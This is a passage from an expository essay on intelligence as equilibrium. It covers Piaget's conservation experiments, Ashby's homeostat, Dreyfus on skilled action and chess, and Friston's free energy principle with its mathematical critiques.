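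Piaget's explanation uses four terms.

- A scheme is a repeatable pattern of action or thought, such as grasping, shaking or counting.
- Assimilation is fitting something new into a scheme one already has. An infant who sees a rattle as a thing to shake is assimilating it.
- Accommodation is changing a scheme to suit the thing. The infant finds that one hand won't hold a large ball and learns to use two.
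- Equilibration is the process through which assimilation and accommodation reach a more and more stable balance, so that the child's schemes cope with more of what happens.

Piaget took assimilation and accommodation from biology. A body assimilates food by breaking it down into substances it can use, and accommodates an unfamiliar nutrient by altering its chemistry. He thought intelligence continues this process with information in place of food.

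Piaget's Genevan colleague Édouard Claparède held that feelings set the goals of behaviour and that intelligence only provides the means, much as Hume had said of reason. Piaget replied that people are also aware of their goals, and that this awareness continually changes those goals.

### Water in a taller glass

Piaget's best-known experiment tests whether a child understands conservation, the fact that an amount stays the same when only its shape changes. The experimenter fills two identical glasses with water to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours the water from one into a taller, narrower glass and asks again whether the amounts are the same.

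A child of four or five usually says that the taller glass has more, because the water comes up higher. She ignores the width and assimilates the new glass to a scheme in which higher means more, which works when the glasses are identical.

If the experimenter uses thinner and thinner glasses, the child may notice how narrow the column of water is and say that there is now less. She may also predict, correctly, that the two levels will match again if he pours the water back. Her judgement that there is more water because the level is higher now conflicts with her judgement that there is less because the column is thinner, and she may change her answer several times.

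At about seven, most children connect the change in the water's height with the change in the glass's width. If 240 cubic centimetres of water stand 8 centimetres deep in one glass, they stand 16 centimetres deep in a glass with half the base. The child doesn't calculate this, but she sees that the extra height makes up for the lost width, and that pouring the water back would undo both changes. Piaget called a mental action an operation when the child can think of it together with the action that cancels it. She now says that the amount must be the same. Her new scheme keeps the old one, since higher still means more when the glasses are equally wide.

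### A balance that is neither rest nor a target

The child's equilibrium is like that of a cyclist, who stays upright by continually steering into each small fall, rather than that of a marble at rest in a bowl. The child can imagine any pouring and how to reverse it, so a new glass doesn't upset her judgement. Her development continues after this. A child who knows that a ball of clay contains the same amount after someone rolls it into a sausage may still think it weighs less, and may correct this only a year or two later. According to Xu, Piaget held that equilibration must both open up new possibilities and conserve earlier structures as parts of later ones. The second requirement matters most in mathematics, where 3 + 2 is still 5 after a child has learned about negative numbers.

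A four-year-old can't be aiming at an idea of quantity that she doesn't yet have, although the phrase "towards which" in Piaget's definition suggests a destination. Piaget explained the direction of development by probabilities that change along the way. At first a child is most likely to notice only the height of the glass, its most striking feature. Repeating that judgement with thinner and thinner glasses makes her more likely to notice the width. Once she has noticed each separately, she is likely to waver between them, and while she wavers she is likely to see that they change together. A child new to the problem is very unlikely to see this, but the earlier steps make it probable. An adult can say that she was heading towards this idea all along, but mainly because the adult already knows how the sequence usually ends.

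### What moves the child on

David Klahr, a psychologist who built computer models of children's thinking, complained in 1982 that assimilation and accommodation had been the "Batman and Robin" of development for forty years, yet nobody understood how they worked any better than at the start. Piaget's account does not specify when a child will notice a conflict, which scheme will change or what will replace it. A child who wavers between height and width could also decide that height matters, or lose interest. *Equilibration*, a passage from a textbook on Piaget, says that the book will seldom use the word, although the idea remains the overarching principle of his theory. Montangero (1992) considers Piaget's description of the structures behind children's reasoning at each age to be his main original contribution, and treats his attempt to explain how children develop as a separate and far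 more ambitious project.

Later experiments indicate that conflict alone may not be enough for children to learn. In 1995, Robert Siegler reported on five-year-olds who had failed a conservation task with rows of objects. Some were told only whether each answer was right, so a wrong answer brought them into conflict with the facts. Others also had to explain how the experimenter had reached the right answer, and they learned considerably more. Their improvement depended on working out the experimenter's reasoning, which Piaget's scheme of disturbance and compensation does not include.

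Children also succeed earlier when the experimenter changes the task. Françoise Frank, who worked with the psychologist Jerome Bruner in the 1960s, hid the glasses behind a screen so that only their tops showed, and poured the water into a wider glass. Without the screen, none of the four-year-olds and 20 per cent of the five-year-olds had said the amount was the same. With the screen, half the four-year-olds and 90 per cent of the five-year-olds did, and many explained it was the same water. When Frank took the screen away, all the four-year-olds changed their minds, but nearly all the five-year-olds kept to their answer.

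In a study that James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson published in the mid-1970s, a "naughty" teddy bear messed up one of two matching rows of counters. Many more of the four- to six-year-olds said the number was unchanged when the teddy moved the counters than when an adult moved them on purpose. Donaldson thought that an adult who rearranges something and then repeats a question seems to expect a new answer. The teddy result may slightly overstate what the children understood, since Chris Moore and Douglas Frye suggested in 1986 that the teddy distracts children from what has happened to the row.

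These findings count against Piaget's explanation of the water task, but they don't refute equilibration itself, because the process could happen at five as well as at seven. Frank's five-year-olds could give the right answer and a reason for it before they had seen any conflict between height and width. Piaget replied that a child can know it is the same water without yet knowing it is the same amount. His reply fits the four-year-olds well, since they abandoned the right answer as soon as they saw the water levels, but it fits the five-year-olds badly.

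Piaget reworked the theory in a 1975 book, titled *The Equilibration of Cognitive Structures* in English. He distinguished the balance between a child's schemes and the objects she deals with, the balance between one scheme and another, and the balance between the separate schemes and her thinking as a whole. He also described three reactions to a disturbance. In an alpha reaction, the child ignores it or explains it away, for example by disregarding the width of the glass. In a beta reaction, she changes her scheme to account for it, so that the width starts to count against the height. In a gamma reaction, she already expects every such change, so a narrower glass no longer disturbs her. This version describes the route to balance in much more detail, but it still doesn't specify what turns an alpha reaction into a beta one. Xu reports the verdict that Piaget left the theory unfinished.

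### A machine that changes its own connections

Ashby built his machine, the homeostat, in 1948 as a model of the adaptive brain, according to Pickering, and described it fully a few years later. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asks how a thing made of parts that only obey physical laws can change its behaviour for the better. His example is a kitten that may spit at a fire, stalk the flames or walk almost into them the first time it meets one, but later sits at just the distance that keeps it warm.

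An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to survive, such as the kitten's body temperature. Ashby proposed that an animal keeps its present way of behaving while its essential variables are safe, and changes it when one strays too far. The change has to begin well before the damage is fatal. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl born without a sense of pain. She had broken her arm without complaint, and more than once the smell alerted her mother that she was leaning against a hot stove.

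The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose angle represents an essential variable. When a magnet swings away from the centre, its unit sends out a current in proportion to the swing, and this current pushes on the magnets of the other three. The settings of the connections determine how hard the current pushes and in which direction. Under some settings the magnets bring one another back to the centre after any push, while under others each magnet makes the next swing further out.

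A rotary switch controls each unit's settings. When the magnet swings past about 45 degrees, the switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet returns. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four units together have 390,625 possible combinations of settings. The positions follow a fixed order, but Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers, so no position is a better guess than the one before.

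Ashby used two of the units in one demonstration. The switch controlled how unit 2 acted on unit 1, and he controlled by hand how unit 1 acted on unit 2.

1. He pushed magnet 2 to one side. Magnet 1 swung the same way, and its current pushed magnet 2 back, so both returned to the centre.
2. He reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. Now magnet 1 pushed magnet 2 further out, magnet 2 pushed magnet 1 further out in turn, and both swung away faster and faster.
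3. The magnets crossed the limit, and the switch in unit 1 moved to its next position.
4. By luck, the new setting reversed the way unit 2 acted on unit 1. The two reversals cancelled out, the magnets went back to the centre and the switch stopped.
5. He pushed magnet 2 again, and it returned. Magnet 1 now swung the opposite way from magnet 2.

When Ashby reversed his connection a second time, the switch had to try three positions before it reached one that worked.

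An ordinary automatic pilot also corrects disturbances, but if a mechanic connects it to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will tip the plane further over and go on doing so until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the tilt crossed the limit, and would then try other connections. It would therefore change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, which is the test that the thermostat failed when someone replaced its heater with a cooler. (Whether the limit is itself a goal is a further question.)

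Ashby saw no inner drive towards change in the machine. He thought all its novelty came from the random changes of setting, as Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) explains. He also claimed, too strongly, that every isolated system whose present state determines what it does next moves towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi points out in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

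### How long a thousand parts would take

Four units can find a stable setting by luck, but a brain has billions of cells. Ashby therefore calculated how long a larger system would need to find one. He assumed a system of N = 1,000 parts, in which each part that is not yet stable has a probability p = ½ of becoming stable in any second.

If all the parts have to succeed in the same second, the machine is like someone who tosses a thousand coins every second until they all land heads at once. With N parts that each have a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all succeed in a given second is p^N, so the average wait is 1 ÷ p^N seconds. For the thousand coins, that is 2^1000 seconds.

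If the parts settle one after another and each stays settled, a part takes 1/p = 2 seconds on average, so the whole system takes N/p = 2,000 seconds.

If all the parts try at the same time and each stays settled after it succeeds, about 500 are still unsettled after one second, 250 after two, and one after ten. The last part settles after about 11 seconds on average.

| How the parts reach stability | Average time for 1,000 parts |
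|---|---|
| All in the same second | About 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another, each success kept | About 33 minutes |
| All in parallel, each success kept | About 11 seconds |

The book gives 8 minutes for parts that settle one after another and half a second for parts that work in parallel. Neither figure fits the book's own formulas, and the formula for parallel parts, 1/p, gives the average time for a single part to settle instead of the time for the slowest of a thousand. These mistakes don't affect the argument, because the corrections are tiny compared with a number that has 292 digits.

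A large system can therefore adapt by trial and error only if it can adapt in parts and keep what has worked. Ashby compares this to the growth of a crystal, which would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place together, but forms easily when each can join regardless of what the others are doing. An experiment on sea anemones shows an animal adapting in parts. After several mouthfuls of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice, an anemone learns to reject the paper. If the experimenter then feeds it on the other side of its mouth, it accepts the paper again until that side has learned too.

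Complete independence also has a drawback, since neither side of the anemone can benefit from the other's experience. Ashby illustrated what is needed with a learner driver. At first, every gear change sends the car towards the pavement. Later, the driver can change gear without disturbing the steering, though both still serve the same journey. Ashby concluded that a brain must consist of parts that are connected at some times and not at others. The calculation proves that some such division is necessary, but it takes the division for granted. In many problems, the hard part is finding out which parts can be settled separately, as it was for the child who had to stop treating height and width separately.

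The homeostat also fails to meet both of Piaget's requirements for equilibration. It opens up no possibilities beyond its 390,625 settings, all of which exist from the start, like the 27 states of the Tower of Hanoi. It also doesn't conserve its adaptations, because adapting to a second situation usually erases its adaptation to the first, and it must then search again if the first situation returns. A single setting might suit both, but such settings quickly become too rare to find as the number of situations grows. If one setting in ten suits any given situation and the machine finds it in a second, finding one that suits twenty situations would take 3.2 billion centuries.

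### Stable, but none the wiser

The most common objection to the homeostat is that it finds a stable state without learning anything about the world. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. The machine keeps no record of the settings that failed. It also can't act before a limit is crossed, so a danger that arrives without warning will destroy it. Ashby admitted this but replied that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps work. But a child who understands conservation can say what will happen to the water before anyone pours it, and can apply the idea to lemonade or sand.

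Di Paolo (2006) defends the word "learned" by separating two timescales. From moment to moment, the machine corrects small pushes with the connections it has. Over a longer time, it can reorganise those connections to cope with a different kind of disturbance, which changes how it responds to pushes. In that sense, its present setting partly reflects what has happened to it. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't planned for when he designed the machine. The machine found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, and when he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again. The setting had depended on a real fact about the machine's circumstances, but it was useless for anything else, and nothing in the machine could distinguish the fibre from any other disturbance.

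Di Paolo also applied Ashby's principle to a simulated robot that moves towards light. Its essential variables are the activity levels of its artificial neurons, and the connections change when a neuron's activity leaves its limits. After he swapped the inputs from the left and right sensors, the robot at first turned away from the light but eventually learned to approach it again. This is much closer to learning about the world. However, an artificial process of evolution had selected the robots for finding light as well as for keeping their neurons within limits, so the tendency to balance had not by itself tied the robot's inner stability to useful behaviour.

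Without such a tie, a system can restore its balance by no longer registering what disturbs it. Ashby showed this with two units by repeatedly pushing magnet 1 through the same angle. Each time the push sent magnet 2 past its limit, the switch moved to a new setting. The fifth setting passed on so little of the push that magnet 2 hardly moved, and the machine kept that setting from then on. Ashby compared this to a snail that stops withdrawing into its shell when someone taps its support repeatedly. That adjustment is sensible for a snail if the taps are harmless. But a child who regains her composure by refusing to look at the width of the glass has done much the same, and Piaget considered that the most primitive reaction to a disturbance.

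So the equilibrium account needs a way to rank balances. Piaget could rank them by how many kinds of disturbance they withstand, but a system that has become insensitive to everything would then rank highest. His remark that intelligence reaches further and further in space and time gives a better standard, because a system that has stopped responding has no reach. But that standard measures how much of the world a creature can deal with, and a creature may be perfectly balanced while dealing with very little of it.

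## Skilled action and free energy as movement towards equilibrium

One of Ashby's machines regained its balance by becoming almost insensitive to what disturbed it. A person practicing a skill, by contrast, learns to notice smaller and smaller departures from balance. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty based his account of perception and action on this in the 1940s, and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, applied it to intelligence. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston later proposed the free energy principle, a mathematical description of how things keep their balance with their surroundings.

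### How practice changes what a person sees

Dreyfus (2002) argues in *Intelligence without representation* that learning and skilled action, which he considers the two most basic forms of intelligent behaviour, do not require the mind or brain to represent the world or a goal.

His main example is driving. An instructor tells a beginner to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. With some experience, she goes by the sound of the engine instead. Once she is competent, she considers her speed and the road surface as she leaves a motorway, and decides whether she is going too fast. Later she feels at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. When she is an expert, she takes her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide.

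Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for the loop between body and world behind this change. On Dreyfus's reading, experience has changed how bends look to the driver, and each one now draws a more exact response. She doesn't compare it with bends she remembers. If a response works badly, she learns to distinguish two kinds of bend that used to look the same. Dreyfus compares this to an artificial neural network, in which training alters the strengths of connections without storing any particular case.

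He doubted that a network without a body could learn human skills. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and he thought people notice the same similarities largely because they have similar bodies. He wrote that disembodied creatures would look "hopelessly stupid" to us. Language models have since proved him wrong about a wide range of tasks, perhaps because the people who wrote their training texts had bodies and wrote about the similarities that mattered to them.

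### The tennis player and the soap bubble

Visitors to a gallery move back and forth in front of a painting until they can take in both the whole and its details, usually without thinking about the distance. Merleau-Ponty thought that people and higher animals are always adjusting themselves in this way, and he called the state they tend towards maximal grip. In Dreyfus's *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, maximal grip means that we always tend to reduce a sense of disequilibrium.

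A tennis beginner tries to watch the ball and keep her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels her arm go up and the racket move to the right angle, as if the court, her opponent and the approaching ball were drawing it there. She could not say what the best angle is, but she feels a tension when something is wrong, and her movement relieves it.

The philosopher John Searle held that every action has conditions of satisfaction, meaning what has to happen for it to succeed, and that the person acting must have these in mind or be able to bring them to mind. The player does seem to need a goal in mind to tell whether her stroke is getting better or worse. Dreyfus agrees that a stroke can succeed or fail, but denies that the player has to represent success. He borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble. Each bit of the film responds only to the forces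 next to it, and the bubble becomes round although nothing in it represents a sphere.

Dreyfus's best evidence against Searle comes from flying instructors, who taught beginners a fixed order for scanning the instruments. US Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' own eye movements in simulated flight and found that the instructors did not follow this order, or apparently any rule. The instructors did not know this, so they can't have been aiming at the pattern their eyes followed. But people also speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, and many linguists infer that the brain represents the rules unconsciously. The instructors' ignorance doesn't rule out a similar unconscious representation of their scanning pattern.

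### Rolling downhill

A child playing hot and cold can find a hidden object without knowing where the clues lead, but only because the person giving them knows where it is. Dreyfus needed a mechanism that could produce such clues without already containing the answer, and he thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found one.

Freeman studied smell in rabbits and proposed that as a rabbit learns, the connections between its neurons change so that the possible states of a brain area form a landscape of hills and valleys. A valley is an attractor, a state that the activity tends to settle into from anywhere nearby. A familiar smell only has to start the activity on the right slope. Dreyfus extends the idea to movement. The sight of the ball puts the player's brain on a slope, her movements take its activity downhill, and she feels the descent as a tension easing. At each moment the slope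 indicates which way is better but not where the bottom is, and the activity can reach the bottom without that information.

The extension to movement is a conjecture, and in a later version, *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus writes only that "we can suppose" the system for movement works like this. A neuroscientist who could read the whole landscape could work out where the movement would end, so the landscape contains information about the end state even if the player has no access to it. Dreyfus allows that an attractor might be called a representation in a very weak sense, so the remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a representation.

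In a note, Dreyfus also limits the account to action in flow, when a person is absorbed and things are going well, and not deliberate action. It fits basic skills for getting around better than it fits conversation, which doesn't seem to reduce any tension. He adds that people seldom reach equilibrium, because the situation changes first and draws them towards a new equilibrium. These limits are sensible, but they exclude much of what people usually call intelligence, such as planning a journey or proving a theorem.

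### A king's tongue twisters

King George VI furiously repeated tongue twisters to overcome his stutter before he announced on the radio in 1939 that Britain was at war. Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, use this example to show what Dreyfus leaves out. Everything about the occasion discouraged the king from speaking. If he had acted only to relieve his tension, he might have left the studio. Instead, he used the tongue twisters to change the situation into one in which he could speak.

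Dreyfus can explain how a skilled person responds to a situation, but Cappuccio and Wheeler think he can't explain how she deliberately creates a better one. They argue that preparatory routines represent a situation that doesn't exist yet. These representations are action-oriented, which means they stand for something in terms of what to do about it, as a detour sign does for a driver, rather than picturing it in detail. Their example from robotics is Toto, which Maja Mataric built around 1990. When Toto kept detecting something close on its right while its compass bearing stayed the same, it stored a "right wall" in its map. Toto found its way around using this map, which consisted of such episodes from its own travels.

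The king's case doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a routine can change a situation without representing anything, just as a cup of tea may calm a speaker. A better example comes from cricket. More than once in 2005, the England batsman Andrew Strauss decided before Jason Gillespie bowled that he would step across and lift a ball of a certain length over the fielders behind him. The ball couldn't have prompted this decision, because it was not yet on its way. It is hard to explain what Strauss did without saying that he had a possible ball in mind.

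### Grandmasters in a hurry

Dreyfus repeatedly uses chess as an example of action without thought. He claims that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds, or even faster, without playing seriously worse, and that at this speed they must rely almost entirely on intuition. To test this, he and his brother had Julio Kaplan, a former world junior champion, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master.

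Dreyfus gives neither the number of games nor the scores, and adding numbers may have left Kaplan some attention for chess. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018) that people deliberate consciously even in games that allow each player one minute in total. She relies partly on two small studies of players and on players' own reports. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (Chang and Lane, 2016) also concludes that fast games leave time to calculate, and that better players calculate more accurately.

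Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured how having less time affects chess players' play. According to the abstract in Chabris's *Selected Publications*, they used a chess program to count the blunders that the same 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of slow, rapid and blindfold games. A blunder was usually a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The rapid and blindfold games came from tournaments in Monaco between 1993 and 1998. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) counted the blunders in those games again with a stronger program and added later tournaments, but they didn't redo the count for the slow games.

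| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Chabris and Hearst, 1993–1998 | Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–1998 | Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow games, about 3 minutes a move | 5.02 | | |
| Rapid games, under 30 seconds a move | 6.85 | 7.21 | 5.84 |
| Blindfold games, at a similar speed | 7.63 | 9.02 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters blundered about once in 200 moves in slow games and once in 146 in rapid ones, a difference they called substantial. Gobet replies in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that blunders rose by only 36.5 per cent even though players had less than a sixth of the thinking time. He would expect a larger rise if players relied mainly on searching through possible moves. But he also points out that top players often lose through accumulated small errors, which a count of blunders leaves out.

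Other evidence is similarly divided. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov, a top grandmaster, played only slightly below his usual level against about half a dozen strong opponents at once. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that greater time pressure was associated with worse moves in a sample of more than 80,000 moves by professionals, even after accounting for how long each move took.

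The results count against Dreyfus's claim that speed does no serious harm, since blunders increased even at a slower pace than he had in mind. But they support his view that experts recognise a great deal at a glance. Gobet argues in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* that Dreyfus and Montero both go too far, and that expert play combines intuition with search.

Timing moves can't show whether recognition needs representations. Gobet explains recognition by patterns of pieces stored in players' memory, while Dreyfus thinks experience has tuned players' responses so that they have nothing to retrieve. Blindfold games are harder for Dreyfus to explain, because he says the best representation of the world is the world itself, and these players can't see the position. They must keep track of it somehow, and they still blunder in fewer than one move in a hundred.

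Some philosophers accept that experts act without deliberating but deny that experts therefore act without reason. *Intuitions without concepts lose the game* (Montero and Evans, 2011) argues that even intuitive chess moves are rational. *Troubles with anti-intellectualism* criticises Dreyfus for confining reason and understanding to explicit deliberation. A player who sees at once that she must defend her king can usually explain why, although she didn't go through the explanation before she moved.

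### Keeping surprise low

Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld, who work in Merleau-Ponty's tradition, proposed in 2014 that Friston's free energy principle mathematically describes the tendency towards a good grip. Friston himself starts by asking what it takes for anything to persist.

A living body occupies only a tiny fraction of the states its parts could be in. Suppose someone's temperature, recorded over a long period, is within the normal range 99.9 per cent of the time. The surprise of an observation o is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p(o). With natural logarithms, a normal reading has a surprise of 0.001 and an abnormal one 6.9. This technical quantity doesn't depend on whether the person feels surprised.

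The person's average surprise is about 0.008, because she is nearly always in her usual range. Something that drifted among 1,000 equally likely states would have an average surprise of 6.9. A system that persists keeps to a limited range of states, so Friston says it can be described as keeping its surprise low. Ashby's essential variables, which must stay within limits, are the clearest examples.

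An animal can't easily calculate surprise, however. To know how probable a sound is, it would have to add up the probabilities of everything that might have caused it. Variational free energy is a quantity that is never below surprise and is often easier to calculate:

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o, s)].

- o is the observation, such as a rustle in the grass.
- s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, such as a fox or the wind.
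- p(o, s) is the probability of that state and that observation together, according to the animal's model of the world. (The model may exist only in the way its body and brain respond.)
- q(s) is the animal's present belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hidden state.
- E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by that belief.

The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(s | o) × p(o), where p(s | o) is the probability of the hidden state once the observation is known. Substituting this splits free energy into two parts:

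F = −log p(o) + E_q[log q(s) − log p(s | o)].

The first part is surprise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the one that the model and the observation justify. It can't be negative, because log x is never more than x − 1. The average of log(p(s | o) ÷ q(s)) is therefore at most the sum of the p(s | o) minus the sum of the q(s), which is 1 − 1 = 0, and the divergence is minus that average. So free energy is never less than surprise, and equals it when the two beliefs are the same.

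Suppose a rabbit's model gives a 20 per cent chance that a fox is nearby. The chance of a rustle is 90 per cent if there is a fox and 15 per cent if there isn't. The joint probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a fox and a rustle, and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for a rustle without a fox. A rustle therefore has a probability of 0.30 and a surprise of 1.204. Once the rabbit hears a rustle, the correct probability of a fox is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 60 per cent.

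| Rabbit's belief that there is a fox | Free energy | Surprise | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as before the rustle) | 1.539 | 1.204 | 0.335 |
| 50% | 1.224 | 1.204 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.430 | 1.204 | 0.226 |

A rabbit that changes its belief to reduce free energy ends up at 60 per cent, the answer probability theory gives. In the free energy theory, perception is this kind of change in belief. But no belief can bring free energy below 1.204, because the rabbit has already heard the rustle. To reduce surprise further, it has to act so that it observes something else.

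### Preferences and the dark room

Friston's account of action is called active inference. An animal compares plans by the observations it expects from each, and its model gives a high probability to the observations it prefers, such as being fed. (Whether these preferences are goals under another name is a separate question.) The usual score for a plan is its expected free energy:

G = −E[log p_C(o)] − expected information gain.

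Here p_C(o) is the probability of an observation under the animal's preferences, and E is the average over the plan's likely outcomes. The animal chooses the plan with the lowest score. The second term rewards curiosity. If the rabbit thinks a fox is 60 per cent likely and could find out for certain by raising its head, this term lowers the score of looking by 0.67, which is all of the rabbit's present uncertainty.

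The formula for F does not directly imply this score. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed in 2021 that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future would penalise information gain instead of rewarding it. Including curiosity in the score is therefore an extra assumption, though a plausible one.

The best-known objection to the theory is the dark room problem. If animals avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Friston answered in a 2012 dialogue with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark that surprise depends on the kind of creature. An animal whose model gives a high probability to being fed will find hunger more and more surprising, however predictable the room is.

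A small calculation shows how the reply works. Suppose an animal's preferences give a probability of 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to being hungry. If it stays in the room, it has a 90 per cent chance of ending the day hungry, and if it looks for food, a 30 per cent chance. Leaving information gain aside, each option's score is the expected negative natural log of the preference probabilities, and the animal chooses the option with the lower score. Staying scores 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and looking for food scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.00 = 0.93, so the animal looks for food. If the two preference probabilities are swapped, staying scores 0.35 and looking for food scores 2.11, so the animal stays and probably goes hungry.

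The reply avoids the absurd prediction, but only because of the preferences. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that a theory can accommodate whatever people do if it can always add a suitable expectation. Defenders can answer that evolution limits the preferences, because animals that expected to be hungry left few descendants. But then natural selection, rather than the tendency to keep surprise low, explains why most animals seek food.

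### Problems in the mathematics

Friston's most ambitious claim is that anything bounded by a Markov blanket will look as if it holds beliefs about its surroundings and updates them correctly. A cell's membrane, for instance, is a Markov blanket if someone who knew its exact state would learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published a technical critique of this argument. They showed that different papers define the blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and that some steps need unstated assumptions. They also constructed systems that meet the original theorem's conditions but break its conclusion, so the theorem, taken literally, is false. When the theorem does hold, the system's supposed belief always equals the correct probability. They concluded that talk of inference was not sufficiently justified, but left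 open whether the general idea was worth pursuing. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and explained which influences between the parts of a system must be absent, which narrows the claim to systems that meet those conditions.

In 2022, Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley asked how many systems have a Markov blanket. They examined very simple systems, whose parts affect one another in proportion to their states, with some random noise. Even when the inside and the outside could interact only through the boundary, the boundary was a Markov blanket only for a narrow range of settings. These settings also required a symmetry between perceiving and acting that would be very unusual in a living thing.

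They also found a problem with a central step, which treats the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of the changes in its states. For example, streets are on average wetter when it rains, but whether a particular street is getting wetter depends on how long it has been raining and how wet the street was before. The step is valid only for systems whose history has no such effect, which excludes animals.

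Some defenders conjecture that large systems with few connections between their parts have at least approximate Markov blankets. Others have reformulated the principle in terms of paths through time instead of long-run averages. Either approach may save a version of the theory, but neither shows that the conditions hold in real brains.

### What could count against it

A pebble also stays within a limited range of states, so it can be described as keeping its surprise low. If the free energy principle applies to everything that persists, conforming to it can't be what makes something intelligent. Friston and his colleagues attribute planning only to systems whose models include the consequences of their own actions. This is a more promising criterion for intelligence, but it is an addition to the principle.

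Critics object that the free energy principle rules nothing out because it has no exceptions. Friston largely agrees, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. Physicists use that principle to derive equations for a particular system, and they test the equations rather than the principle on its own. Mel Andrews likewise argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is a piece of mathematics, which can't be true or false of anything in particular until someone uses it to build a model. This defence is fair, but it also means that a successful model is weak evidence for the principle, since a failed one would not have counted against it.

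The experiments therefore test particular models. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected a dish of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. The cells received a short, predictable signal when their activity moved the paddle to the ball, and four seconds of unpredictable noise when the paddle missed. Their rallies became somewhat longer within minutes, as one would expect if neurons change until their input is more predictable. But a homeostat might improve in the same way, because the noise could disturb its connections after each miss, while after each hit they would be left alone.

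Takuya Isomura, Friston and two colleagues ran a more exact test in 2023. They stimulated cultured rat neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, and many of the neurons came to respond mainly to one signal or the other. The researchers used early recordings to build a model that reduces free energy, and it predicted later changes in the connections between neurons fairly well. The task was far simpler than anything an animal does, but the model's predictions could have turned out wrong.

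In 2025 researchers at VERSES, a company that builds AI on Friston's ideas, published AXIOM, a program that learns simple video games in 10,000 steps. It is built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that move and collide, and it chooses the actions with the highest sum of expected reward and expected information gain. With the same amount of practice, it generally did at least as well as two strong reinforcement learning programs. The assumption about objects probably explains much of this, since a program that doesn't have to discover objects has less to learn, however it chooses its actions.

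## Whether the rival accounts really do without goals

Even AXIOM, a program built on Friston's ideas, seeks reward. A defender of the goal-based account could explain this by saying that every rival account has a goal hidden in it. If so, the critics have picked particular goals and given them other names.

### Where the goals might be

Of the rival accounts, the Island of Knowledge definition is the easiest to charge with relying on a goal. In Big Think's wording, an intelligent system is "striving to remain alive and vibrant", and staying alive is a goal in the ordinary sense. Supporters can answer that it isn't one goal among others, since an organism that could not die would have no reason to care about anything. That may explain why staying alive is special, but it is still a goal. The definition is therefore goal-based but allows only one goal. If a mountaineer plans a brilliant and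 very dangerous climb, her planning counts as intelligent when intelligence is defined as goal-directed problem solving, but not under the Island of Knowledge definition taken literally.

Pask's conversations may start from goals, but the participants needn't be aiming at understanding. Two neighbours arguing about a fence may each want only to win, and still come away able to explain the other's case. Understanding is then the observer's standard rather than the neighbours' goal. This is a good defence as far as the neighbours are concerned, but the observer still has a test for success: teachback, in which each participant explains the other's case. Esposito's defence is simpler, because she offers no definition of intelligence that could include a goal.

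Ashby's homeostat fits Newell and Simon's idea of a problem well. It starts in one of 390,625 settings, its moves are the turns of its switches, and its test for success is whether all four magnets are within their limits. Ashby could reply that crossing a limit starts the search but doesn't guide it. The machine never compares two settings, and nothing in it represents the state it will end up in. In McFarland's terms, it is goal-achieving like the woodlouse rather than goal-directed like the rat. Dreyfus defends his tennis player in much the same way.

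The child in Piaget's theory doesn't aim at equilibrium either, and her development has no goal. But she wants things throughout it, because Piaget traced all behaviour to needs.

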